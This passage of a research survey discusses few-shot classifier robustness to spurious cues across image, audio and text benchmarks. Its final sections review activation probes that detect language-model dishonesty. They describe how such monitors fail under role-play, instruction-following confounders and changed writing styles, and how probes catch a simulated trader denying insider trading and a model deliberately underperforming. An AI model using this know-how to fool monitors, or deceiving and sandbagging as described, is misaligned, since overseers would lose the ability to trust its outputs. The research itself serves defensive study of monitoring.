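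Training on many artificial tasks with different cues helped. The resulting model did well on the original bird pictures, which it had never seen, and still worked when the added vector was up to about 40% as long as the average image vector. When the two were equally long, the model failed completely, while conventional classifiers still gave useful results with 32 or more examples.

The experiment provides little evidence about prompted language models, which learn from far more varied data. However, Harutyunyan and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found in-context learning in large multimodal models to be highly susceptible to spurious correlations.

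### How planted cues differ from real ones

In FewSTAB and in Tang and colleagues' main prompts, the support set contains no counterexamples. If a real cue is right 90% of the time, only about 7% of support sets with five examples from each of five classes would contain none. The planted tasks therefore resemble an unlucky sample from an archive with a 90% cue, or a typical sample from one where the cue almost never fails. They don't show how much one or two counterexamples in the support set would help.

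The cues also differ in how natural they are. FewSTAB uses unaltered photographs and attributes that occur in them, but it relies on a caption model to identify those attributes. When Zheng and colleagues replaced that model with another, the ranking of the methods hardly changed, although the two models' attributes for bird photographs matched only 59% to 70% of the time. The comparison between methods may therefore be reliable even where individual attributes are wrong.

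*SpurAudio* mixes real recordings at realistic volumes, but the mixtures lack the echoes of a shared room. To check how realistic they are, the researchers compared the average CLAP vector for each sound with the average for the same sound in FSD50K, a large collection of everyday recordings. The cosine similarity was 0.92 for crows but only about 0.56 for laughter and sighs, so the results may be a better guide for animal calls than for human sounds.

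Ordinary data has no obvious counterpart to a sentence such as "This is a shortcut." at the end of every positive review, though something similar could occur if all the positive examples came from a website that adds the same footer to each page. The Shakespearean rewriting is closer to a common problem, in which the examples of each class come from different authors and the classifier learns the authors' styles.

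The effect of additional labels also depends on the setting. Gaps grew as the number of examples rose from one to five per class in images and audio, but shrank as it rose from two to eight in total in Tang and colleagues' prompts. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason. The additional examples always carried the same cue, so the experiments don't test whether more labels help by including counterexamples, which is the usual reason for collecting them.

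As with challenge sets, the loss in ordinary use depends on how common counterexamples are. A class-average head on CLAP loses 8.3 points when every task has mismatched backgrounds. If one task in ten had them, and accuracy within each kind of task stayed the same, it would lose 0.8 points.

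## Benchmarks of natural distribution shift with few labels

Benchmarks of natural distribution shift, such as WILDS, test classifiers on shifts that a real user could meet. Any cue that stops working in the shifted data can lower the score, even if no one suspected it. Challenge sets and planted cues, by contrast, start from a cue that a researcher has already thought of.

The drawback is that a lower score can have several causes. Suppose the film classifier loses ten points when it moves from the archive to a newspaper. It may have relied on directors' names, but the newspaper's reviews may also be longer, use unfamiliar words or express milder opinions, any of which could lower the accuracy of a classifier that ignored the names.

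### Photographs, camera traps and tissue slides

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, compared image classifiers on three datasets, two of them from WILDS.

| Dataset | Task | Training images | Full training set | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object | 1,000, 5,000 or about 13,000 | over a million | five sets, including sketches, artworks and unusual viewpoints |
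| iWildCam | 182 animal species | 1,370, 12,973 or 25,931 | 129,809 | other camera traps |
| Camelyon | tumour or no tumour | 3,000, 15,000 or 30,000 | 302,436 | slides from another hospital |

Only the ImageNet experiments are few-shot in the usual sense, with 1, 5 or about 13 photographs per class. The smallest Camelyon training sample has 1,500 images per class. Singh and colleagues also tuned their classifiers on separate labelled validation sets. The Camelyon validation set had 33,560 images, 11 times as many as the smallest training sample.

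Each encoder stayed frozen while a head was trained on its vectors. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three sample sizes, with in-distribution accuracy first in each cell and out-of-distribution second. All the encoders shown share the same design, a medium-sized vision transformer. MSN and DINO were pretrained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned images and can also classify without a trained head, by comparing an image with the class names.

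| Encoder | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no labelled images | 67.9% / 57.4% | 9.7% / 16.8% | 50.5% / 51.6% |
| CLIP, new head | 50.8% / 27.5% | 23.8% / 19.1% | 84.9% / 77.3% |
| MSN | 61.4% / 22.8% | 24.8% / 19.7% | 86.4% / 78.8% |
| DINO | 56.7% / 22.0% | 27.4% / 19.8% | 86.9% / 84.3% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet labels | – | 22.3% / 18.6% | 83.4% / 83.2% |

On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP, which uses none of the labelled photographs, performed best under shift. On Camelyon, the same classifier did no better than chance, and DINO with a trained head was the most accurate. In-distribution accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy under shift either. On Camelyon, MSN was 3 points more accurate than the encoder pretrained with labels on familiar hospitals, but more than 4 points less accurate on the new one.

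Among smaller encoders, self-supervised transformers generally did better than convolutional networks, but no encoder or size was best on all three datasets. The ranking on iWildCam means little because the encoders with trained heads scored within about a point of one another under shift.

Singh and colleagues did not have a theoretical explanation for these differences. A plausible one is that pretraining helps when the pretraining data include images like the new ones. Captioned images from the web include many drawings and paintings of ordinary objects, but probably few labelled tissue slides. If so, CLIP's advantage on ImageNet comes partly from having trained on sketches, which is different from ignoring spurious cues.

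### Methods that help with full data and fail with less

Singh and colleagues then tested four methods that had improved robustness with large training sets. LP-FT trains the head before the rest of the network. WiSE-FT averages the weights of a network before and after fine-tuning, and Model Soups averages several fine-tuned networks. RobustViT trains the network to base its answer on the object instead of the background.

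On ImageNet, most of these methods helped at every sample size. RobustViT, the only one aimed at a particular cue, raised MSN's out-of-distribution accuracy by 5.3 to 5.7 points with 1 to 13 photographs per class. WiSE-FT with CLIP scored by far the highest, but almost entirely because of CLIP's pretraining. Its accuracy under shift was 57.9% with one labelled photograph per class and 58.4% with 13, compared with 57.4% for CLIP with no labelled photographs.

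The results on Camelyon were much less consistent. The next table shows the change in out-of-distribution accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an MSN encoder trained without these methods. The CLIP rows average two runs.

| Method | 3,000 images | 15,000 images | 30,000 images | All 302,436 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, LP-FT | +2.4 | −3.1 | +0.9 | +7.5 |
| MSN, WiSE-FT | +2.4 | −2.7 | +1.8 | +12.7 |
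| MSN, Model Soups | +2.9 | −1.9 | +2.8 | +11.7 |
| CLIP, LP-FT | +1.7 | −2.2 | −6.4 | +7.6 |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT | +9.8 | +7.9 | +10.4 | +14.3 |
| CLIP, Model Soups | −2.9 | −0.3 | +3.7 | +9.5 |

All six combinations beat the baseline with the full training set, but five did worse than the baseline with 15,000 images. The comparison is imperfect because the baseline is a frozen encoder with a trained head in the first three columns and a fully fine-tuned network in the last. But the baseline's accuracy stayed between 77% and 80%, so the methods themselves must have become less accurate.

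Spurious cues can't explain the whole pattern. CLIP with LP-FT scored 87.6% on the familiar hospitals when trained on 3,000 images, but 76.1% when trained on 30,000. More images from those hospitals should not make a classifier worse at recognising tumours in them, so something probably went wrong in training. Chance also had a large effect. With 3,000 images, two runs of this method had nearly the same accuracy on the familiar hospitals, but one scored 74.2% on the new hospital and the other 87.4%.

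Singh and colleagues conclude that only WiSE-FT with CLIP significantly improved robustness across the datasets and sample sizes, and they call weight averaging promising. On Camelyon, however, they gave all the weight to the fine-tuned network, so there was no averaging. An equal mixture had a mean score of 60.0% under shift with the smaller samples, compared with 87.7% for the fine-tuned network alone.

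On iWildCam, some methods helped only when there were few labels. LP-FT with CLIP scored 5.7 points above the baseline when trained on 1,370 images, but 6.1 points below it when trained on the full training set.

### A worked example of effective robustness

CLIP with LP-FT also shows why a higher out-of-distribution score doesn't prove that a classifier relies less on spurious cues. When the iWildCam training sample grew from 1,370 to 12,973 images, the model's accuracy rose from 19.9% to 23.9% on new cameras and from 19.9% to 32.6% on the cameras it was trained on.

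To calculate effective robustness, Singh and colleagues fitted the curve that predicts out-of-distribution accuracy from in-distribution accuracy $x$, using ImageNet-pretrained models trained without the special methods:

$$\beta(x) = \sigma\!\left(0.85\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} - 0.496\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For the smaller sample, $x = 0.199$ and the curve predicts 15.7%. The classifier scored 19.9%, so its effective robustness was 4.2 points. For the larger sample, $x = 0.326$ and the curve predicts 24.8%, which gives an effective robustness of −0.8 points. These figures use averages over two runs. The single-run values in the benchmark's results are 3.6 and −0.5.

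The curve's average error is 1.5 points, so the second value is indistinguishable from zero. The extra images made the classifier better at recognising animals, but an ordinary model that improved as much on the usual cameras would have done about as well on the new ones. The results show no sign that the classifier became less dependent on the usual cameras, and it lost the advantage it had with fewer labels.

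High effective robustness doesn't prove that a classifier avoids spurious correlations. CLIP without labelled images has the highest value in the iWildCam comparison, 8.5 points, but it recognises only 16.8% of the animals at the new cameras and 9.7% at the usual ones. Since it had no labelled camera-trap images to learn from, the gap between these scores probably comes from the test sets, perhaps because they contain different species.

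The same caution applies to newer results that report only accuracy. *Beyond Class Tokens* (2025) trains a CLIP-based classifier on 16 images per ImageNet class and claims strong robustness. Its accuracy is higher than that of CoOp, an older method that learns the prompt, by 3.5 points on ImageNet, 2.4 on a newly collected version of the test set and 1.9 on sketches. These gains could come entirely from recognizing the objects better.

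### Sample efficiency in language models

A model that needs fewer labels has less opportunity to learn patterns peculiar to its training source. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tests whether such models are more robust. If two models have the same in-distribution accuracy, the one that reached it with fewer labelled examples is more sample-efficient, and the one with higher out-of-distribution accuracy is more robust.

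It is hard to train two models to exactly the same accuracy, so Liu and colleagues trained each model on samples of many sizes and interpolated between the results. They used 14 datasets covering entailment, sentiment and question answering, and varied the fine-tuning method, the model size and the amount of pretraining text one at a time.

Fine-tuning with a fill-in-the-blank prompt improved sample efficiency and average robustness when labels were scarce. Its advantage over fine-tuning with a new classification head disappeared at about 130 examples for sentiment and 1,000 for entailment. Even with fewer examples, the prompt didn't improve robustness to every shift. A model trained on MNLI needed fewer labels with the prompt, but was no more accurate on SNLI than a conventionally fine-tuned model with the same MNLI accuracy.

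Zero-shot models were no more robust than models trained on a few labels. They were on or below the trend line for prompt-based fine-tuning. This counts against the idea that every labelled example from a source makes a classifier more dependent on that source.

Larger versions of BERT needed fewer labels for sentiment, entailment and question answering, but average robustness improved substantially only for sentiment. The largest version was no more robust than the next largest until it scored about 92% on the film-review dataset it was trained on. Liu and colleagues suspected that training was unstable with fewer than 1,000 examples. Pretraining on more text improved sample efficiency on all three tasks, but improved average robustness only for entailment and sentiment.

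In one case, Liu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, and tested them on IMDb, which contains whole reviews. The larger models were more accurate on SST-2 but no better on IMDb, so their effective robustness was lower. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length of IMDb reviews, which none of the models had learned to handle. The benchmark would therefore show a loss of robustness even if no model used a spurious cue. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) likewise concluded in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* that some out-of-domain tests give little insight into robustness.

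These older results come from models that are small by current standards, and Liu and colleagues did not test in-context learning. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) cites evidence that large language models with a few examples in the prompt lose less accuracy under distribution shift than smaller fine-tuned models, though no method worked everywhere.

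*Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) reports a similar result for Italian medical text. Fine-tuning improved models with one to two billion parameters on six datasets they had not trained on, but the much larger Qwen3-32B did better overall with four examples in its prompt. This comparison changed both method and model size, as did the older studies that Mosbach and colleagues criticised. The large model also had an easier task, since at least some of its four examples came from the dataset it was tested on, while the fine-tuned models saw no examples from that dataset.

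### Vision-language models since 2025

*Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* is a closer successor to the image experiments. In it, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) adapted CLIP with 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per ImageNet class and tested it on four shifted datasets. The table shows some of their results.

| Method | What it trains | In-distribution, 4 per class | In-distribution, 16 per class | Out-of-distribution, 4 per class | Out-of-distribution, 16 per class |
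|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with detailed class descriptions | nothing | 69.6% | 69.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| CoOp | the text prompt | 70.3% | 71.7% | 59.7% | 59.2% |
| Deep VPT | extra vectors in the image encoder | 70.5% | 72.8% | 59.7% | 59.1% |
| FLYP | the whole model | 71.8% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 58.2% |
| Linear probing | a head | 71.4% | 73.4% | 59.6% | 60.5% |
| LoRA | small additions to the weights | 70.6% | 72.9% | 59.9% | 60.6% |

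The extra labels always raised in-distribution accuracy, but they slightly lowered accuracy under shift for CoOp, deep VPT and FLYP. This would be expected if those methods had learned patterns specific to ImageNet, although Wang and colleagues didn't test which patterns. With 16 images per class, ten of their 22 methods were less accurate under shift than CLIP with good descriptions and no labelled images. All 22 beat CLIP with simple prompts, so whether few-shot training seems to damage robustness depends partly on the quality of the prompts CLIP is given.

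The losses are far smaller than those in Singh and colleagues' experiments, where a new head cut CLIP's out-of-distribution accuracy by half. Newer methods usually keep CLIP's information about class names, for instance by using the names' text vectors as the head's starting weights, which probably explains much of the improvement.

Fine-tuning on a small sample can also harm accuracy under distribution shift less than fine-tuning on a large one. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning CLIP on the full ImageNet training set lowered its accuracy on artworks and other renditions from 77.6% to 65.6%. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on 16 images per class, accuracy on the same kind of test rose from 74.0% to 75.3%.

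When to stop training also matters. This fine-tuned model scored 72.3% in-distribution and 59.3% under shift after 50 passes through the 16-shot sample, compared with 72.6% and 60.9% after three passes. Wang and colleagues found the three-pass stopping point without more ImageNet labels, by balancing accuracy on the training images against accuracy on about 50 web images per class. They tuned most of the competing methods on the ImageNet test set, so those results look better than a user with 16 labels per class could expect.

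VEST reached 75.4% accuracy in-distribution and 64.2% under shift, but it also trained on about 500 web images per class. Those images helped most on sketches, raising accuracy by 4.7 points. They may have included drawings, in which case the sketch test was no longer much of a shift. *Training-Only Heterogeneous Image-Patch-Text Graph Supervision for Advancing Few-Shot Learning Adapters* (2026) claims that few-shot training leaves CLIP's robustness intact. This claim also needs care, because it relies on an average that includes ordinary ImageNet.

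So far, no encoder is always the most robust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared models trained on large datasets and found that vision-language models took 14 of the top 15 places for out-of-distribution accuracy. With 16 labels per class, which encoder did better under shift depended on the training method. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, which learned from images alone, it beat CLIP in-distribution (77.0% to 72.3%) but lost under shift (55.6% to 59.3%). With VEST, DINOv2 beat CLIP both in-distribution (79.4% to 75.4%) and under shift (67.5% to 64.2%).

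Results also depend on the type of shift. With 16 images per class, the method in *Logits DeConfusion with CLIP for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) did well on the newly collected ImageNet photographs, but its results on sketches were disappointing. Most of these studies still use versions of CLIP from 2021, so they show progress in training methods more than in encoders. Without labels, CLIP remains weak on images other than everyday photographs, and *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) again found it no better than guessing on Camelyon.

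## Stress tests of detectors trained on a model's internal activations

A frozen encoder with a small head can also monitor a language model. A probe takes the model's own activations as input instead of image vectors and learns to classify the model's responses, for example as honest or dishonest.

Confirmed cases of dishonesty are often scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider a developer who has thousands of ordinary responses but only a handful of bad ones, because training removed most of the bad behaviour or because it occurs only in rare circumstances. The problem is therefore few-shot only in the positive class, the bad responses.

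Most experiments on such probes used open models from 2024, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2, so the exact scores apply to older models. Some also covered Gemma 3, from 2025, and Gemma 4, from 2026.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

At each layer, a language model computes a vector for every token. In the largest version of Gemma 3, this vector has 5,376 numbers. To get one vector $h$ per response, researchers usually average over the tokens or take the last one. A linear probe then estimates

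$$p(\text{dishonest} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

with weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \omega_i \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right),$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for a dishonest response and $-1$ for an honest one. A larger $C$ makes the probe fit the examples more closely. The factor $\omega_i$ stops the common class from dominating. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave both classes equal total weight, so with 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts 350 times as much as a negative.

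With 5,376 weights, a probe is usually overparameterised, so its accuracy on the training data says almost nothing about which cue it uses.

Studies of probes mostly report AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe that followed a cue always pointing to the wrong label would get 0, because it would rank every negative above every positive.

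AUC doesn't depend on a decision threshold or on how rare the positives are, so a poor detector can have a high AUC. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are dishonest, and a threshold that flags 1% of the honest responses catches half of the dishonest ones. The probe then raises 999 false alarms and 50 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 is real. For this reason, Tyagi and Heimersheim also report recall, the share of positives that a probe catches, at a threshold that flags 1% of the negatives.

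### Extra negatives and synthetic positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether having many negative examples can make up for having few positive ones. They first trained probes on Gemma 2's activations to recognise spam in emails from the energy company Enron. They trained one version on equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails, and the other on the same spam with 1,750 ordinary emails.

The comparison was repeated with MASK, an honesty benchmark. In MASK, the model first gets a neutral question to check that it can answer correctly, then is pressured to answer falsely. Here the probes used Llama 3.3's activations, and the version with extra negatives had 340 honest responses.

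The table shows how much the extra negatives changed each score, averaged over the five probe designs with the highest AUC. For the last two rows, the researchers tested the Enron probes on spam in text messages.

| Test data | Positive training examples | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron email | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
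| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With ten or fewer positives, the extra negatives clearly helped on data from the training source, possibly because they expose cues that fit the positives only by chance. Suppose all five spam emails in a sample happen to mention a weekday, as do 10% of ordinary emails. A sample of five ordinary emails has a 59% chance of containing no mention of a weekday, and so no evidence against the cue. A sample of 1,750 ordinary emails would contain about 175 that mention one.

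Extra negatives from Enron can't expose an inherited cue in the same way. If Enron's spam shares a property that its ordinary emails never have, that property separates the two classes as well with 1,750 ordinary emails as with five. This would fit the results on text messages, where AUC barely moved and recall fell. But text messages also differ from emails in length and vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't show that an inherited cue caused the loss.

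Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried adding positives generated by GPT-4o mini, which was given between one and ten real spam emails and prompted to write similar ones. Doubling the number of positives this way worked best for the five leading probe designs, raising AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, especially when there were very few real emails.

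Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes began to overfit to the generator's style. When five real spam emails are expanded twentyfold, GPT-4o mini generates 95 of the 100 positives and none of the negatives, so its style is a very reliable cue in training but useless on real email. They also found that some of the generated emails were very similar to each other.

The effect depended on the type of probe. A probe that compares each email with the average of each class lost the most, which would happen if the generated emails pulled the spam average towards their own style. Probes that used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, kept improving even at twentyfold. Having GPT-4o mini write ordinary emails too would test this explanation, because its style would then appear in both classes.

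Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for current language models, and they measure their gains against balanced training with equally few positive examples. The results support using spare negative examples, but they don't show that ten examples are enough to detect dishonesty in a new setting.

### Role-play and three confounders

Dishonest answers usually differ from honest ones in several ways at once. For example, a model trained to be honest tends to assign higher probability to true answers than to false ones, so a probe could do well by measuring likelihood alone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes, and a chat-adapted version of one of them, for reliance on such cues.

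In the main test, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 each answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once playing a character whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave 8,916 responses. The test includes only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character.

Von Klinski and colleagues count the character's false answers as lies because they contradict what the model says by default. This is debatable, since a model that plays a flat-earther on request may not be deceiving anyone. Their practical reason is that the person reading the answer sees the same falsehood either way.

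In the first version of the test, each response follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can get every label right by detecting only the role-play prompt. In the second version, the true and false answers both follow the role-play prompt, so the probe can distinguish them only by the answer. The true answer is less likely than the false one and breaks character.

Three further tests set truth against one suspected cue at a time. Von Klinski and colleagues call these cues confounders.

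The likelihood test has 200 answers. The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most previous answers are wrong, which makes another wrong answer much more likely than a right one. Because the more likely answer also earns the point, the test doesn't completely isolate likelihood.

The persona-belief test also has 200 answers. For instance, a prompt states that a character named Nora privately believes 7 times 6 is 13, but doesn't tell the model whether to agree with her. The true answer contradicts her belief without breaking any instruction.

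The compliance test has 400 answers to questions that specify a bracket format. One question asks the model for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two candidate answers are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. Other questions ask for round brackets, so neither kind of bracket always marks the correct answer.

The table gives the AUCs for Llama 3.3, with one row for each kind of training data.

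| Training data | Role-play, separate prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
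| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
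| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes score well when each response is paired with its own prompt, but each scores below chance on at least one of the three confounder tests. Compliance lowers their scores the most. The probe trained on 129,776 replies ranks a wrong answer that follows instructions above a right answer that doesn't in about 97% of comparisons.

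Scores in the second role-play test may have dropped because the model didn't write half of the answers under that prompt, and probes might handle any such text badly. To check this, Von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, which also hadn't produced half of them. Seven of the nine earlier probes still scored higher than they had under the role-play prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991. Under the assistant prompt, the true answer is again the likely and obedient one, so the result suggests that the probes respond to those cues.

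A probe can pass all three tests and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on each test. On role-play, it scored 1.000 with separate prompts but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounders to find.

### Training data that separates truth from obedience

The probe in the last row of the table is a logistic regression on one vector per response, no more complex than the others. Most of its training data comes from an earlier probe. The data consists of basic facts about city locations, Spanish words and chemical symbols.

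A third of the data consists of true and false statements that follow the request "Please state a fact." Another third consists of negated statements, such as a claim that a city is not in Russia. In the remaining third, a prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer to a yes/no question. For example, the prompt tells the model to always answer "No" and asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both possible answers and label "Yes" as honest because it is correct.

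These forced-opposite questions are counterexamples to two cues, obedience and probability. The honest answer disobeys the prompt and is very unlikely, since the models put more than 99% of the probability on the answer they were told to give. Across the full training set, obedience predicts the right label about two-thirds of the time and the wrong one otherwise, so a probe can't fit the data using obedience alone.

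Von Klinski and colleagues started with the probe trained on plain statements and built it up in stages. Reading the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last word of the statement, raised the AUC on role-play with separate prompts from 0.628 to 0.900, but raised the compliance score only from 0.070 to 0.164. Putting the statements into a chat didn't improve either score. Adding forced-opposite questions on the same two topics, cities and Spanish words, raised the role-play score to 0.981 and the compliance score to 1.000. Adding the third topic, chemical symbols, made no further difference.

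Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those confounders. The role-play results are better evidence, since the training data contains no characters. The new probe averaged at least 0.900 on all three models in both role-play tests, which none of the earlier probes did.

The new probe did much worse on some characters than it did on average. On Gemma 3, it scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books when both answers followed the same prompt. The probe trained on 129,776 replies did slightly better in that test overall, averaging 0.934 compared with 0.900 for the new probe.

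### Writing style

A training set can also be narrow because every response has the same neutral tone. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on answers to factual questions, half written under instructions to be honest and half under instructions to answer falsely. The paper's description of the data implies 600 training questions, or 1,200 responses. On new responses of the same kind, the probes scored at least 0.998 for all four sizes of Gemma 3.

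Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including slang, formal academic prose and pirate speech. The average AUC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter version and to 0.485, slightly below chance, for the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more closely and so overwrite the stylistic differences the probe had learned to use.

As a remedy, Kumar added responses in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. The average AUC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one.

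In the second experiment on the larger model, training the probe on varied styles instead of only neutral responses raised its score on the four unseen styles from 0.921 to 0.983. The earlier score of 0.485 is not a comparable baseline because it came from a different layer. The gain of 0.062 is still useful because it removes more than three-quarters of the remaining ranking error.

The change also undermines Kumar's account of model size. In the second experiment, probes trained only on neutral responses averaged 0.910 across the eight styles for the smaller model and 0.918 for the larger one. The larger model's disadvantage was gone even without styled responses in the training data, so varied training can't have removed it.

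These probes may not detect false answers. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have given the right answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these responses as deceptive as the falsehoods, with AUCs between 0.998 and 1.000 for both. Kumar concludes that the probes detect the deceptive instruction, which might still be useful as a sign of intent. Adding responses in the style of pirates and poets to the training data wouldn't change this, because the instruction to lie accompanies every deceptive example in every style.

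### The choice of instruction pair

Many probes learn from the difference between two instructions. In a common design, the same factual statement follows an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and the probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. Researchers leave out the last few tokens of the statement so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true instead.

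Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested how much the wording of these requests matters. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2, each with a set of about 200 facts, and varied the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

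These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The instructions ranged from telling white lies to forging evidence, while all the training sets consisted of short factual statements. A training set with facts embedded in long conversations might have made more difference.

On MASK questions about facts that Gemma 2 knew, the detector trained with the usual instruction pair had an AUC of 0.374, so more often than not it ranked honest responses as more deceptive than dishonest ones. A detector trained with a pair that contrasted inconvenient truths with convenient falsehoods had an AUC of 0.697 with the same number of training facts. That contrast is closer to MASK, where the model is under pressure to lie.

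Natarajan and colleagues chose that pair after seeing the results, which makes the improvement look larger than a user could expect. Across ten test sets, the usual pair averaged 0.689, and the best pair for each test set averaged 0.797. A single pair chosen in advance using 150 labelled validation examples averaged 0.721.

Two checks tested whether matching the pair to the kind of deception would work in practice. In the first, the pair that did best on half of a test set was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The second used newly generated test sets for 16 kinds of deception, and the matching pair beat the usual one on 12 of them. Both results favour matched probes, but a user would need to know what kind of deception to expect.

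The usual probe also raised false alarms on fiction. In another example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and was asked whether Boeing had known about software faults in an aircraft. It answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the reliance on obedience that von Klinski and colleagues found.

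### Too few examples or too narrow a sample

Tyagi and Heimersheim's results on Enron email suggest that detectors relied on chance cues because they had too few examples. With up to ten positive examples, adding negatives or a few synthetic positives made a substantial difference. With 50 to 150 positives, extra negatives made almost no difference, which suggests that the real examples had already ruled out most of the chance cues.

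The failures on compliance instead suggest that the training sample was too narrow. The probe trained on a single question about being a helpful AI scored 0.046, and one trained on 129,776 replies scored 0.032. Von Klinski and colleagues don't give training sizes for the other probes, including their own, so they can't show how many forced-opposite questions a probe needs. But adding that one kind of example worked after a very large training set had failed.

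Kumar's experiment is harder to classify because adding styled responses made the training set both larger and more varied, and Kumar did not test the effect of adding the same number of neutral responses instead. The gain more likely came from the variety, since the probe already scored almost perfectly on neutral responses.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, come closest to holding the number of labels fixed. They trained a probe for Llama 3.1 on 231 role-play responses, 59 honest and 172 deceptive, and tested it on three other kinds of deception. Its AUC was 0.874 when a simulated trader was asked to confirm that it hadn't used inside information, 0.706 when the trader reported on its own trades, and 0.606 when the model deliberately underperformed on a task.

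They then described each activation by its position along the 100 directions in which the training activations varied most. For each new kind of deception, they searched for a small set of these directions that transferred well, and refitted the probe on the same 231 responses using only that set. The AUC rose to 0.929 on the trading reports and to about 0.83 on deliberate underperformance. The 231 labels were therefore enough to fit a good probe once the directions were chosen, but not enough to choose them. The search needed labelled examples from the new data, so these scores are an upper limit on what a user without such labels could achieve.

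Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose directions without those labels. A language model read the training responses at either end of each direction, described the difference between them, and rated how likely it was to indicate deception elsewhere. Using the 19 highest-rated directions raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. The ratings weren't always a good guide. One direction the search had picked for both tests got a low rating because it seemed to separate talk of medical leave from talk of project deadlines.

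None of these studies trained a probe on ten or fewer real dishonest responses and tested it against confounders such as compliance. Such a probe could suffer from both problems. Adding honest responses would help only with cues that also appear in some of those responses.

Forced-opposite questions get around the shortage of real cases of dishonesty because anyone can write a simple false statement, such as one about the symbol for oxygen. It is still unclear how well probes trained on such statements transfer to the behaviour that developers care about.

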